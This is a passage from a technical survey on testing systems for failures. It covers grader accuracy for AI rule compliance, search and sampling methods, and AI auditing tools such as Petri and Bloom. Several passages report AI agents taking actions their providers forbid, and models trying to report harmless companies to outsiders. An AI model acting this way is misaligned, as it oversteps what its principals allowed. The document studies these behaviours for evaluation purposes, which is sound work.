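Lee and colleagues' correction remains valid if violations are more common in the labelled set than in the test, as long as s and c stay the same. That condition can fail when researchers compare two models, because a grader may judge one model's answers more accurately than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this on multiple-choice questions using J = s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for those by Gemma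 3. Because the correction divides by J, such a mismatch causes a larger error when the grader is weak. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, correcting both models with the same s and c gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

Fiedler recommends labelling some responses from each model and reporting each model's J, the difference between the J values, and the interval for that difference. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share one correction. An alternative method, PPI++, adjusts the grader's average using its errors on labelled responses, and it performed better with weak graders in Fiedler's simulations. But it generally needs human labels for every model, and Lee and colleagues show that methods of this type give wrong estimates when the violation rate differs between the labelled set and the test.

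### What audits of published rules have found

Ahmed and colleagues start by requiring that, at a minimum, a company's model satisfy the company's own rules, as graded by the company's own model. On this measure, Anthropic scored 81.6 per cent, OpenAI 75.9 and Google 64. Google's score is based on rules written in 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

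The graders also differed in strictness. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-4.1 the strictest. Both slightly favoured their own responses under their own company's rules. Two graders' scores for the same model and rules could differ by more than 9 points, more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

OpenAI's own test gave compliance rates from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the improvement to changes in the Model Spec after the older models were trained. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. With 596 prompts, the difference between 87 and 89 per cent could be due to chance. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading, and Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that this may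 have raised its score slightly, though they tested different models.

*Constitutional Adherence* summarises Anthropic's test, in which an investigator model sets up situations across 40 areas where Anthropic's constitution calls for different behaviour from that of a generically well-behaved model. The transcripts are scored from −3 to +3. A model therefore gets little credit for good behaviour that any well-trained model would show. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high.

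Results look much worse in scenarios that tempt a model to break a rule. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes a 2026 test of 16 models in scenarios involving something their providers' usage policies prohibit. Every model took forbidden actions, at rates from 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3. However, providers rely largely on customers to follow these policies, so a breach doesn't necessarily violate the rules a company has written for the model itself.

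### Conflicting rules and disagreeing graders

A model can also fail because no response would satisfy all the rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, searched for such cases. They had language models write requests that brought two values from a list of 3,307 into conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

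Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured how much the models' answers differed. The answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged each response by majority vote. All five models failed in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios where they had behaved most alike, but in 9.7 per cent where they had differed most. If five different responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could satisfy them. In one case, answering a request with both dangerous and legitimate uses violated a safety rule, while refusing violated the rule to assume best intentions.

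The 9.7 per cent isn't necessarily the share of scenarios with contradictory rules, though. Graders that object to any answer on a contentious subject would produce the same pattern, and the failures include responses whose compliance the graders found ambiguous. The figure rises to 49.4 per cent if one grader's objection is enough to fail a response.

The graders often disagreed. Of 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent, o3 35.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5 per cent of the responses, compared with about 51 per cent expected from random flagging at the same rates. Fleiss' kappa for all three graders was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

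Some disagreement comes from bad graders. A grader is unreliable if it changes its verdict when it rereads the same response, and probably too strict if it flags more responses than the others under every rule. The rule is more likely to be the cause when otherwise consistent graders disagree about it and its wording gives some support to each verdict. Zhang and colleagues read the graders' explanations and concluded that most disagreements were of this kind. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The Model Spec required accuracy but didn't specify whether omissions could violate that requirement.

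Human graders don't necessarily resolve such cases. Ahmed and colleagues had three paid raters label 60 responses, and kappa for the three pairs of raters was 0.23, −0.02 and 0.01. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it tends to be low when nearly all responses comply, as they did here. But one rater's answers were almost unrelated to everyone else's, including the model graders', which suggests a problem with that rater rather than with the rules.

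The correction formula doesn't work for an ambiguous rule, because sensitivity and specificity can only be measured against a right answer. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disputes. When people disagree and have no such procedure, a separate count of disputed responses is more informative than a corrected rate.

Graders can also agree on a verdict that few people would want. In Ahmed and colleagues' audit, a user asks for CPR instructions because a friend is lying unconscious by a pool and the ambulance hasn't arrived. Three models gave the steps, and all the graders marked their answers non-compliant. The rule was supposed to prevent imminent harm, but its wording called for a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording and the graders' narrow reading of it.

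### How precise should a rule be?

The obvious remedy for disagreement is more precise rules. Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, more examples and explicit treatment of borderline cases. Ahmed and colleagues found it easy to grade responses against the rule that refusals should normally take one sentence, without preaching. Chan notes that a ban on certain content is easier to assess than a duty to balance two principles. Precise rules also help outsiders see what a company has committed to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticises Anthropic for leaving the model to balance the principles in its constitution, because this leaves the intended behaviour unspecified when the principles conflict.

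The CPR case shows that a rule with exact wording applies even where its author would have made an exception. Nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, which is a reason to explain the purpose of a rule and leave room for judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the document around five values so that models can use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Examples can make such values easier to apply, but only if they include difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

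The lane example has the same trade-off. Two graders could disagree about whether a car at 2.4 metres obeys the rule "keep comfortably to the lane", but the car passes under the 2.5-metre limit. A fixed limit makes most sense where a single violation would be serious and exceptions are rare, as with OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors. Strict rules about tone or helpfulness are more likely to forbid good responses, so some disagreement between graders may be worth accepting.

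Publishing compliance rates could distort this choice. Chan warns that pressure to show good results may lead developers to make rules vague or leave out difficult ones. A vague rule is easy to pass. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, and the graders passed both the models that only refused and those that also suggested safer ways to stay protected.

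## Searching for a failure

*Falsification* is the search for a counterexample. It requires only a way to run the system and a way to check each run against the specification. The simplest method is to draw disturbances at random until a run fails. But a mature system fails so rarely that random draws may never find a failure, so most methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next disturbances.

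### The loop

A falsification program repeats four steps:

1. Choose a sequence of disturbances.
2. Run the simulator and record the trajectory.
3. Compute the robustness score, which is negative if the run violates the specification.
4. Stop if the score is negative. Otherwise, use the scores so far to choose the next sequence.

In a three-step run of the lane example, the final offset is x(3) = 0.25 w(0) + 0.5 w(1) + w(2). Under Assumption B the offset can reach 2.625 metres, so only pushes close to the maximum take the car past 2.5 metres. A program that draws each push uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5 metres will produce such a combination about once in 10,400 runs.

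The score makes the search much shorter. Suppose the program starts with no pushes, changes one push at a time and keeps every change that lowers the score. The first run scores 2.5. Setting the three pushes to 1.5 one after another lowers the score to 1.0, 0.25 and −0.125, so the fourth run is a counterexample. Even if the program tries −1.5 first each time, it finds the counterexample in only seven runs.

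Under Assumption A, the same program gets the car to 1.75 metres in three steps, a margin of 0.75. The margin falls to 0.502 after ten steps and approaches 0.5 in longer runs, because n full pushes in a row produce an offset of 2(1 − 0.5ⁿ) metres, which never reaches 2. No failure exists, but someone who sees only the scores can't be sure of that.

Random draws do even worse when a failure needs two unlikely things at once. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a truck and trailer, where reaching a goal position counts as the "failure". Few steering sequences bring the truck near the goal, and few of those leave both tractor and trailer pointing the right way. If 1 in 1,000 sequences meets the first condition and 1 in 100 of those meets the second, a random search needs about 100,000 runs on average to find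 a failure. They instead train a generative model on inputs and trajectories together and shift it towards combinations that look like failures. Because the simulator takes a lot of computation, they use it sparingly, to learn which combinations those are.

### Choosing the next run

The lane car's failure is easy to find because pushing the car further to the right never raises the score. In most systems the score has many *local minima*, sequences that score lower than all similar ones without being failures. A program that only accepts improvements gets stuck at these. *Simulated annealing* avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse sequence, while other methods make more use of the results of earlier runs.

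The *cross-entropy method* searches with a probability distribution instead of a single candidate. It draws a batch of sequences, keeps those with the lowest scores, fits the distribution to them and draws again. It often keeps between 1 and 20 per cent of the batch, according to Corso and colleagues' survey. For the lane car, the distribution would shift towards pushes to the right. The method relies on the tendency of bad runs to resemble each other. If there are two very different ways to fail, a simple distribution may concentrate on one and miss the other.

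*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For any untried sequence, the model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then runs a sequence whose predicted score is low or very uncertain. The method works because similar disturbances usually produce similar scores. The extra calculation is worthwhile when a single simulation takes minutes or hours. The usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with long sequences or large numbers of runs.

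Both methods treat a whole sequence as one point in a space that grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Monte Carlo tree search* builds the sequence step by step instead, so that many runs share the same beginning. At each branching point it takes the branch with the largest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

Here Q estimates the reward from that branch, with a higher reward for runs closer to failure. N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches the program has rarely tried, so the program keeps exploring them. At the edge of the tree, the program adds a new branch, completes the run with random disturbances, and uses the result to update Q along the path.

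Another kind of tree, the *rapidly exploring random tree*, grows towards states that the system has not yet visited. According to Stanford AI Lab, this method found failures of an adaptive cruise control system in which the car in front moved in complicated ways. The method requires access to the simulator's state and a way to measure the distance between two states, neither of which Monte Carlo tree search needs.

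*Reinforcement learning* produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing each disturbance based on the current state. Under Assumption B, the policy "always push 1.5 metres to the right" makes the lane car fail in any run of at least three steps. Policies suit long runs and simulators with their own randomness because they respond to what has happened instead of fixing every disturbance in advance. But Corso and colleagues warn that training can be brittle and require many simulations.

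### Finding a likely failure

Any counterexample shows that the simulated system can fail, but some don't help an engineer much. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, and no driver could avoid every such collision. With a probability model of the disturbances, the engineer can look for the *most likely failure*, the failing sequence with the highest probability density.

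Under Assumption C, the density of a sequence of pushes is proportional to exp(−2 Σ w(t)²). The most likely failure is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squares that takes the car to its limit. The last push counts in full towards the final offset, the one before it counts half, the one before that a quarter, and so on. The sum of squares is smallest when the pushes are proportional to these weights. In a long run, the most likely failure ends with pushes of about 0.47, 0.94 and 1.875 metres, each twice the one before. The whole sequence brings the car to exactly 2.5 metres, so a violation needs slightly larger pushes.

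| Failure under Assumption C | Sum of squared pushes | Density relative to the most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Growing pushes that end with 0.47, 0.94 and 1.875 | 4.69 | 1 |
| One push of 2.5, no others | 6.25 | about 1/23 |
| Three pushes of 1.5, no others | 6.75 | about 1/62 |

The three equal pushes that a search under Assumption B finds first are therefore a poor guide to how the car would fail under Assumption C. If C describes the real wind, a gust that builds up is the more plausible cause of failure.

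A program can search for such failures by lowering the robustness score until it finds a counterexample, then raising the probability density. *Adaptive stress testing* combines both aims in a reward for tree search or reinforcement learning. At each step, the program adds the logarithm of the disturbance's density to the reward. At the end of the run, it adds a fixed amount if the system failed, or subtracts the distance by which the run missed a failure. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying densities, so among failing runs, the most likely one has the highest total reward.

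The fixed reward for a failure has to be large enough that the program gains by causing one. In the lane example, each push w carries a penalty of 2w², ignoring a constant that is the same for runs of equal length. The most likely failure has a total penalty of about 9.4. The best run without a failure has a total of about 2.3, nearly all of it for the miss distance. Unless the reward exceeds about 7, the program does better by hardly pushing the car.

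### Stress-testing an aircraft collision avoidance system

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state was not accessible. The tree search controlled only the simulator's random seeds and returned to an earlier point in a run by replaying the seeds that had led there. The seeds determined how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instructions to follow. The pilots followed every instruction perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

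The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none with the same computing time as the search. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered them towards it, so the 18 per cent isn't a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had near mid-air collisions in about 0.017 per cent of almost six million ordinary simulated encounters.

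The failures helped the developers because each came with a complete record. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages about who should climb, because the system coordinated them in pairs. They ended up with the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

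Other failures needed a sudden, violent manoeuvre that pilots rarely make. Lee and colleagues think these failures are even less likely in practice than under their probability model, because their simulator left out the early traffic alerts that warn real pilots. An unrealistic model of the disturbances can therefore make the most likely failure unrealistic too.

Finding the most likely failure also doesn't show how many other kinds there are. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tried to sample from all the failures of a simulated car at a junction, each in proportion to its probability. Their method works backwards from collisions to estimate the chance of failure from every state. Each vehicle has 900 possible states, so two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, which is manageable, but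 five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. For five vehicles, they solved the problem separately for each pairing of the tested car with another vehicle, then trained a neural network to combine the solutions. In both settings, their method found more failures than the methods they compared it with.

### A language model as the search engine

The methods so far use only numbers. A person asked to make a car exceed a speed limit would know to press the accelerator without running experiments. In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published a falsifier that uses a language model to exploit this kind of knowledge. Its prompt contains the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten most recent runs, each with its score, some output values, and the moment that determined the score. The language model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats.

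Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested it on 21 specifications from ARCH-COMP 2025, a competition for tools that check systems combining software and physical parts. The benchmarks included an automatic transmission, a chain of cars following each other and an aircraft that must avoid hitting the ground. The competitors had used methods such as simulated annealing, Bayesian optimisation and tree search. Each tool had ten attempts per specification. The competition allowed up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues stopped at 100 to save money.

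They ranked the tools by the number of successful attempts and then by the average number of simulations in those. With GPT-5 mini, their falsifier came first on 14 of the 21 specifications, including two ties. On six, its first input was a counterexample in all ten attempts. The table shows how much the results varied. In all five rows, the best competition tool was FReaK, which fits a simplified mathematical model to the system and calculates a bad input from it.

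| Specification | Language model | FReaK | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 10 of 10, average 1.0 simulations | 10 of 10, average 4.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Car's speed while engine speed stays low | 10 of 10, average 3.3 | 10 of 10, average 7.4 | 10 of 10, average 74.4 |
| Gear changes (one of four rules) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, average 8.7 | 1 of 10, after 923 |
| Neural-network controller | 1 of 10, after 97 | 10 of 10, average 2.0 | 10 of 10, average 38.6 |
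| Distances between cars (hardest rule) | 5 of 10, average 58.6 | 10 of 10, average 176.7 | 0 of 10 |

The limit of 100 simulations may have prevented the language model from succeeding in some attempts. It also makes the average of 58.6 in the last row look better than it is, because the average leaves out any success that would have taken more than 100 simulations. Neither problem affects the 14 first places, where all ten attempts succeeded.

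Meaningful names account for much of the advantage. With the smaller GPT-5 nano and a bare prompt that contained only numbered inputs and scores, the speed specification took 25.2 simulations on average, and one attempt failed. Adding the formula and the names cut the average to 1.4, with no failed attempts. Output values and critical moments helped most on the rules that combined speed with engine speed. But on one of the car-following rules, GPT-5 nano succeeded in all ten attempts with the bare prompt and in only seven with the full one.

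The method is weak where names are uninformative or the score stays flat. Gears change in whole steps, so many different inputs produce the same score and the model can't tell whether it is getting closer. The method is also slow. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per iteration on the transmission benchmark, so the method makes most sense when each simulation takes a long time to run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest a hybrid, in which a language model explores and a numerical method refines its best attempts.

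### Searching for failures in language models

When the system under test is a language model, the loop stays the same but a grader replaces the formula. Anthropic released two open-source tools of this kind in late 2025. With one of them, Petri, a researcher writes a plain-language description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, much as a tree search does. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

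In Anthropic's first trial, Petri tested 14 models on 111 such descriptions. Some models tried to report a company to outsiders for supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models might be responding more to the pattern of the story than to actual harm. A fixed list of questions would probably have missed this behaviour, because it appeared only after the auditor had created a fictional company with documents and email.

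Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, writes many scenarios that might provoke it, runs them and has a judge score each conversation. It reports the share of conversations in which the behaviour clearly appears. Like the 18 near collisions in 100 encounters, this share measures how often the search succeeds.

The judge may be wrong, so someone has to read the transcript before treating it as a counterexample. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a bad transcript shows that the model can behave this way, but researchers have to repeat the run to find out whether it does so regularly. There is also no accepted probability model of what users write, so "the most likely failure" has no exact meaning here. Researchers instead have to judge whether a scenario is realistic, which is difficult when another model has invented all of it.

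### From the simulator to the real system

A counterexample shows that the simulated system violates its specification, but the real system may behave differently. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measured how often simulated and real results agree by repeating simulated scenarios on a test track in California. The tests used a real car running the Apollo self-driving software and a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform. The car turned right at a junction while the dummy crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

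About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated runs violated this rule. Fremont and colleagues chose seven of the simulated cases and ran each several times on the track.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 1 | 14 |

Of the eight track runs expected from simulation to be unsafe, five were (62.5 per cent), and 93.3 per cent of the runs expected to be safe were safe. Both simulated failures occurred at least twice on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. However, the samples are small. Even if the eight runs had been independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 62.5 per cent would be about 24 to 91 per cent, and the runs came from only two cases.

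In the one unsafe run among the cases expected to be safe, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation. Fremont and colleagues had chosen this case because it was close to failing ones, so a small difference on the track could make it fail. No run from the cases they had classed as robustly safe violated the rule.

Some of the differences came from the track equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Others came from the simulator, where the car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight slope imprecisely. The driving software also behaved differently across five simulations of exactly the same case. A replay on the real system therefore needs several runs, which take a lot of work. Eight people spent half a day setting up the track and another half day on about 25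 runs.

The track runs also showed why the car failed. Before the collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the six unsafe runs, it switched back and forth between giving way and overtaking.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure does not by itself prove that none exists. In the gear-change row above, the language model made ten attempts of 100 simulations each without finding a failure, yet FReaK needed fewer than nine simulations on average to find one. In the lane example under Assumption B, a set of a thousand random three-step runs has about a 91 per cent chance of missing the failure. When it does, the result looks the same as under Assumption A, where there is no failure to find.

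Engineers can measure how thoroughly a search has covered the possible disturbances, for example by the size of the largest gap between the sequences it has tried. But even a small gap can contain a failure. The failing pushes under Assumption B occupy one corner of the space, about a ten-thousandth of its volume.

Checking whether the same search finds planted faults is more informative. Under Assumption A, an engineer could lower the lane car's limit from 2.5 to 1.9 metres. Breaking the new limit takes at least five pushes to the right, nearly all at full strength. If the search quickly finds a run that does this, it can evidently drive the car close to its extremes, and its failure to break the original limit is stronger evidence that the car stays within it. Finding the planted fault would still provide little evidence about a different kind of fault, such as a steering rule that stops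 working after the thousandth step.

Anthropic tested Bloom in this way by instructing models to show ten unusual behaviours. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, the ordinary model showed the behaviour about as often. A system with known weaknesses can serve the same purpose. Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and then for the reverse. From 2,700 encounters each way, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. This result at least agreed with ordinary simulations, which had also shown ACAS X to be safer.

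A test also has to create the conditions it is meant to test. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) disturbed simulated robots, for example by delaying commands to one arm, and checked in every run whether the disturbance had taken effect. They tried 74 combinations of task, robot controller and disturbance but obtained valid evidence for only 63. Counting the other 11 as passed would have made the robots look safer than the evidence supported.

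The results also show how much the meaning of a search that finds no failures depends on the specification. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule, so a search for unfinished tasks alone would not have counted any of these runs as failures.

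## Estimating how often the system fails

An engineer deciding whether to release a system needs to know how often it will fail, not only that it can. Corso and colleagues say that estimating this failure probability is important for acceptance and certification. The simplest way to estimate it is to sample runs from the probability model of the disturbances and count the failures, but this takes a very large number of runs for a system that rarely fails.

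### Counting failures

If k of n independent runs fail, the estimated failure probability is k/n. The standard error of this estimate, its typical distance from the true probability P, is √(P(1 − P)/n). For rare failures, the relative error, which is the standard error divided by P, is more informative. It is about 1/√(nP), where nP is the expected number of failures, so about 100 failures give a relative error of 10 per cent, however many runs that takes.

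In the lane example under Assumption C, each push adds 0.25 to the variance of the offset, and the steering rule cuts the existing variance to a quarter. After a few steps the variance settles at 0.25/(1 − 0.25) = 1/3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.577 metres. The limit of 2.5 metres is 4.33 standard deviations from the centre, so the chance that the car is over the limit at a given late step, such as step 50, is about 7.5 in a million, the number used in the calculations below. The chance that the car exceeds the limit at some point in a long run is higher, and in an endless run it is certain to do so.

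In a test of 100,000 independent runs, there is a 47 per cent chance that none fails at step 50. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 13 million runs.

When no run fails, the estimate is zero and so is the standard error calculated from it, which is clearly too confident. An upper bound is more useful. If the failure probability is P, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − P)ⁿ. This is below 5 per cent whenever P is more than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100,000 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent bound is therefore 30 in a million, four times the true value. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. After k failures, the bound is the largest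 failure probability that would still produce k or fewer failures at least 5 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent means that the method gives too low a bound in at most 5 per cent of tests. It isn't the probability that this particular system is safe enough, which would also depend on what the engineer believed before the test.

Counting failures can work if each simulation takes little computing time. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a car with noisy sensors that meets another vehicle at a junction. In the one of their four scenarios where collisions were rarest, they ran 707.2 million simulations and found 1,028 collisions, or 1.45 per million. With that many collisions, the estimated rate has a relative error of about 3 per cent. The four scenarios together took three weeks on a computer cluster.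 If each simulation had taken a second, one computer would have needed 22 years for the rarest scenario alone.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws runs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Let p(w) be the probability density of a disturbance sequence w under the real model and q(w) its density under the new one. The failure probability is

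P = ∫ fail(w) p(w) dw = ∫ fail(w) [p(w)/q(w)] q(w) dw

where fail(w) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The second form is an average over runs drawn from q, in which each failure counts p(w)/q(w) instead of 1. This weight is the *likelihood ratio*. If a failure is a thousand times as likely under q as under p, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) state in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that, for the estimate to be right on average, q must be able to produce every failure that p can produce. The ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to their real likelihood. Every weight would then equal P, so one run would be enough. But computing those weights requires already knowing P.

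For the lane car, the most likely failure is a good guide. It ends with pushes of about 0.47, 0.94 and 1.875 metres. Suppose the program draws each push from a normal distribution with the usual standard deviation of 0.5 metres, but centred on these values instead of zero. The final offset is then 2.5 metres on average, and about half the runs fail. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of all the pushes gives a weight that depends only on the final offset x:

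weight = exp(9.375 − 7.5x)

A run that ends just over the limit counts as about 1/12,000 of a failure, and a run that ends at 3 metres counts as 1/500,000.

The squared relative error of either method after n runs is V/n, where V measures how much the results vary from run to run. For plain counting, V is about 134,000, because nearly every run gives 0 and a rare one gives 1. For the shifted pushes, V is about 4.9. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 13 million runs with plain counting and about 490 with the shifted pushes.

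The shift multiplies the density of each run by exp(7.5x) and rescales the result. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Khandait and colleagues prove that tilting is the smallest change, under a standard measure of the difference between distributions, that raises the average of a score to a chosen level.

### Learning where to sample

Most systems have no equation that shows where to shift the disturbances, and Delecki and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of disturbances. A badly chosen q can give a worse estimate than plain counting. Delecki and colleagues' program trains a neural network to choose the distribution of the next disturbance from the system's current state. In each round, the program draws new runs, is more likely to add those closer to failure to its collection, and trains the network to imitate the collection.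 For a pendulum balanced upright, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning. This produced falls on both sides, whereas 200 ordinary runs produced none.

Wang and colleagues trained a *diffusion model*, a type of generative model best known for making images, to produce sensor errors that lead to collisions. Each round of training used the error sequences that had brought the two vehicles closest together. Training took 16 hours on one graphics card for the scenario that had needed 707 million simulations. The model produces examples of failures, but estimating the failure probability from them still requires the likelihood ratios.

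Another way to run fewer simulations is to replace the simulator with a statistical model that predicts which inputs cause failures. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit such a model in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, then apply importance sampling to its predictions, which take almost no computation. They tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, varying the angle of approach and the distance. At the time, the method was supplementing work to certify parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft. If the statistical model fails to predict a region of failures, the estimate leaves out that region.

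### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. For the lane car, the program first finds the offset that a tenth of runs exceed at step 50, about 0.74 metres. It copies the runs that exceed this offset and discards the rest. Then it makes small random changes to the copies' pushes, rejecting any change that brings the offset below 0.74 metres. Apart from this restriction, the pushes keep the probabilities given by C. About a tenth of these new runs exceed 1.34 metres, and the program repeats the procedure from that offset.

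The next levels are 1.78, 2.15 and 2.46 metres. About 75 per cent of the runs beyond 2.46 metres are also beyond 2.5 metres. Multiplying the shares gives 0.1⁵ × 0.75, or 7.5 in a million.

With six stages of about 4,500 runs each, the relative error would be 10 per cent if the runs in each stage were independent. Copies of the same survivor resemble each other, so reaching that error takes more than 27,000 runs in total. That is far more than 490 runs, but splitting doesn't require knowing in advance which pushes cause the failure. It requires only a score that gets steadily worse as a run approaches failure. If the score stays flat until the last moment, as it can with gear changes, it can't be used to select the runs that are closer to failure. Splitting can also discard, at an early level, the runs that would have led to a different type of failure.

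### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Suppose the lane specification also banned offsets of more than 2.5 metres to the left. The failure probability would double to about 15 in a million. The sampler that pushes the car to the right would still give about 7.5 in a million, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 6 to 9 in a million after 490 runs. This interval excludes the true value, and more runs would only narrow it.

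The condition for a correct average still holds, because a run from the shifted distribution can end on the left. But this happens about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ runs, and that run would have a weight of 1.6 trillion. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but practically every test gives half the true value. If the program pushes the car to the left in half of its runs, it finds both types of failure and again needs only about 490 runs, but an engineer who hasn't thought of failures on the left has no reason to do this.

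Dietrich and colleagues limit the damage by drawing only a share α of the runs from the shifted distribution and the rest from the original one. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for an equal mixture. They derive an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − β for any number of runs:

P ≤ m + √(2v ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the weighted results. The bound can need many runs to become tight because it allows for failures that the sampler has missed. With an equal mixture and 95 per cent confidence, the last term alone is about 17/n. After 490 runs, the bound on the lane car's failure probability is therefore at least 3.5 per cent. Reducing this term to 7.5 in a million takes about 2.3 million runs.

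The bound does better when failures are less rare. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a cruise control system whose starting positions were considered safe on the assumption that the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared. In the simulation, the car could brake at only 3. In this test, the bound approached the true failure probability faster than the bound from plain counting did.

### What hours and miles of testing can show

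These methods save runs only in a simulator, where the engineer controls the disturbances, so tests in the real world have to rely on counting failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered flight software that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes three billion hours without a failure. One copy of the software would have to run for about 342,000 years, or a thousand copies for 342 years.

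Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers repair faults, which they showed still requires far too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and choose the output by vote. Simultaneous failures would be extremely rare if the programs failed independently, but programmers can make the same mistakes, and no feasible test could establish independence at such low failure rates.

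*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applies a similar calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

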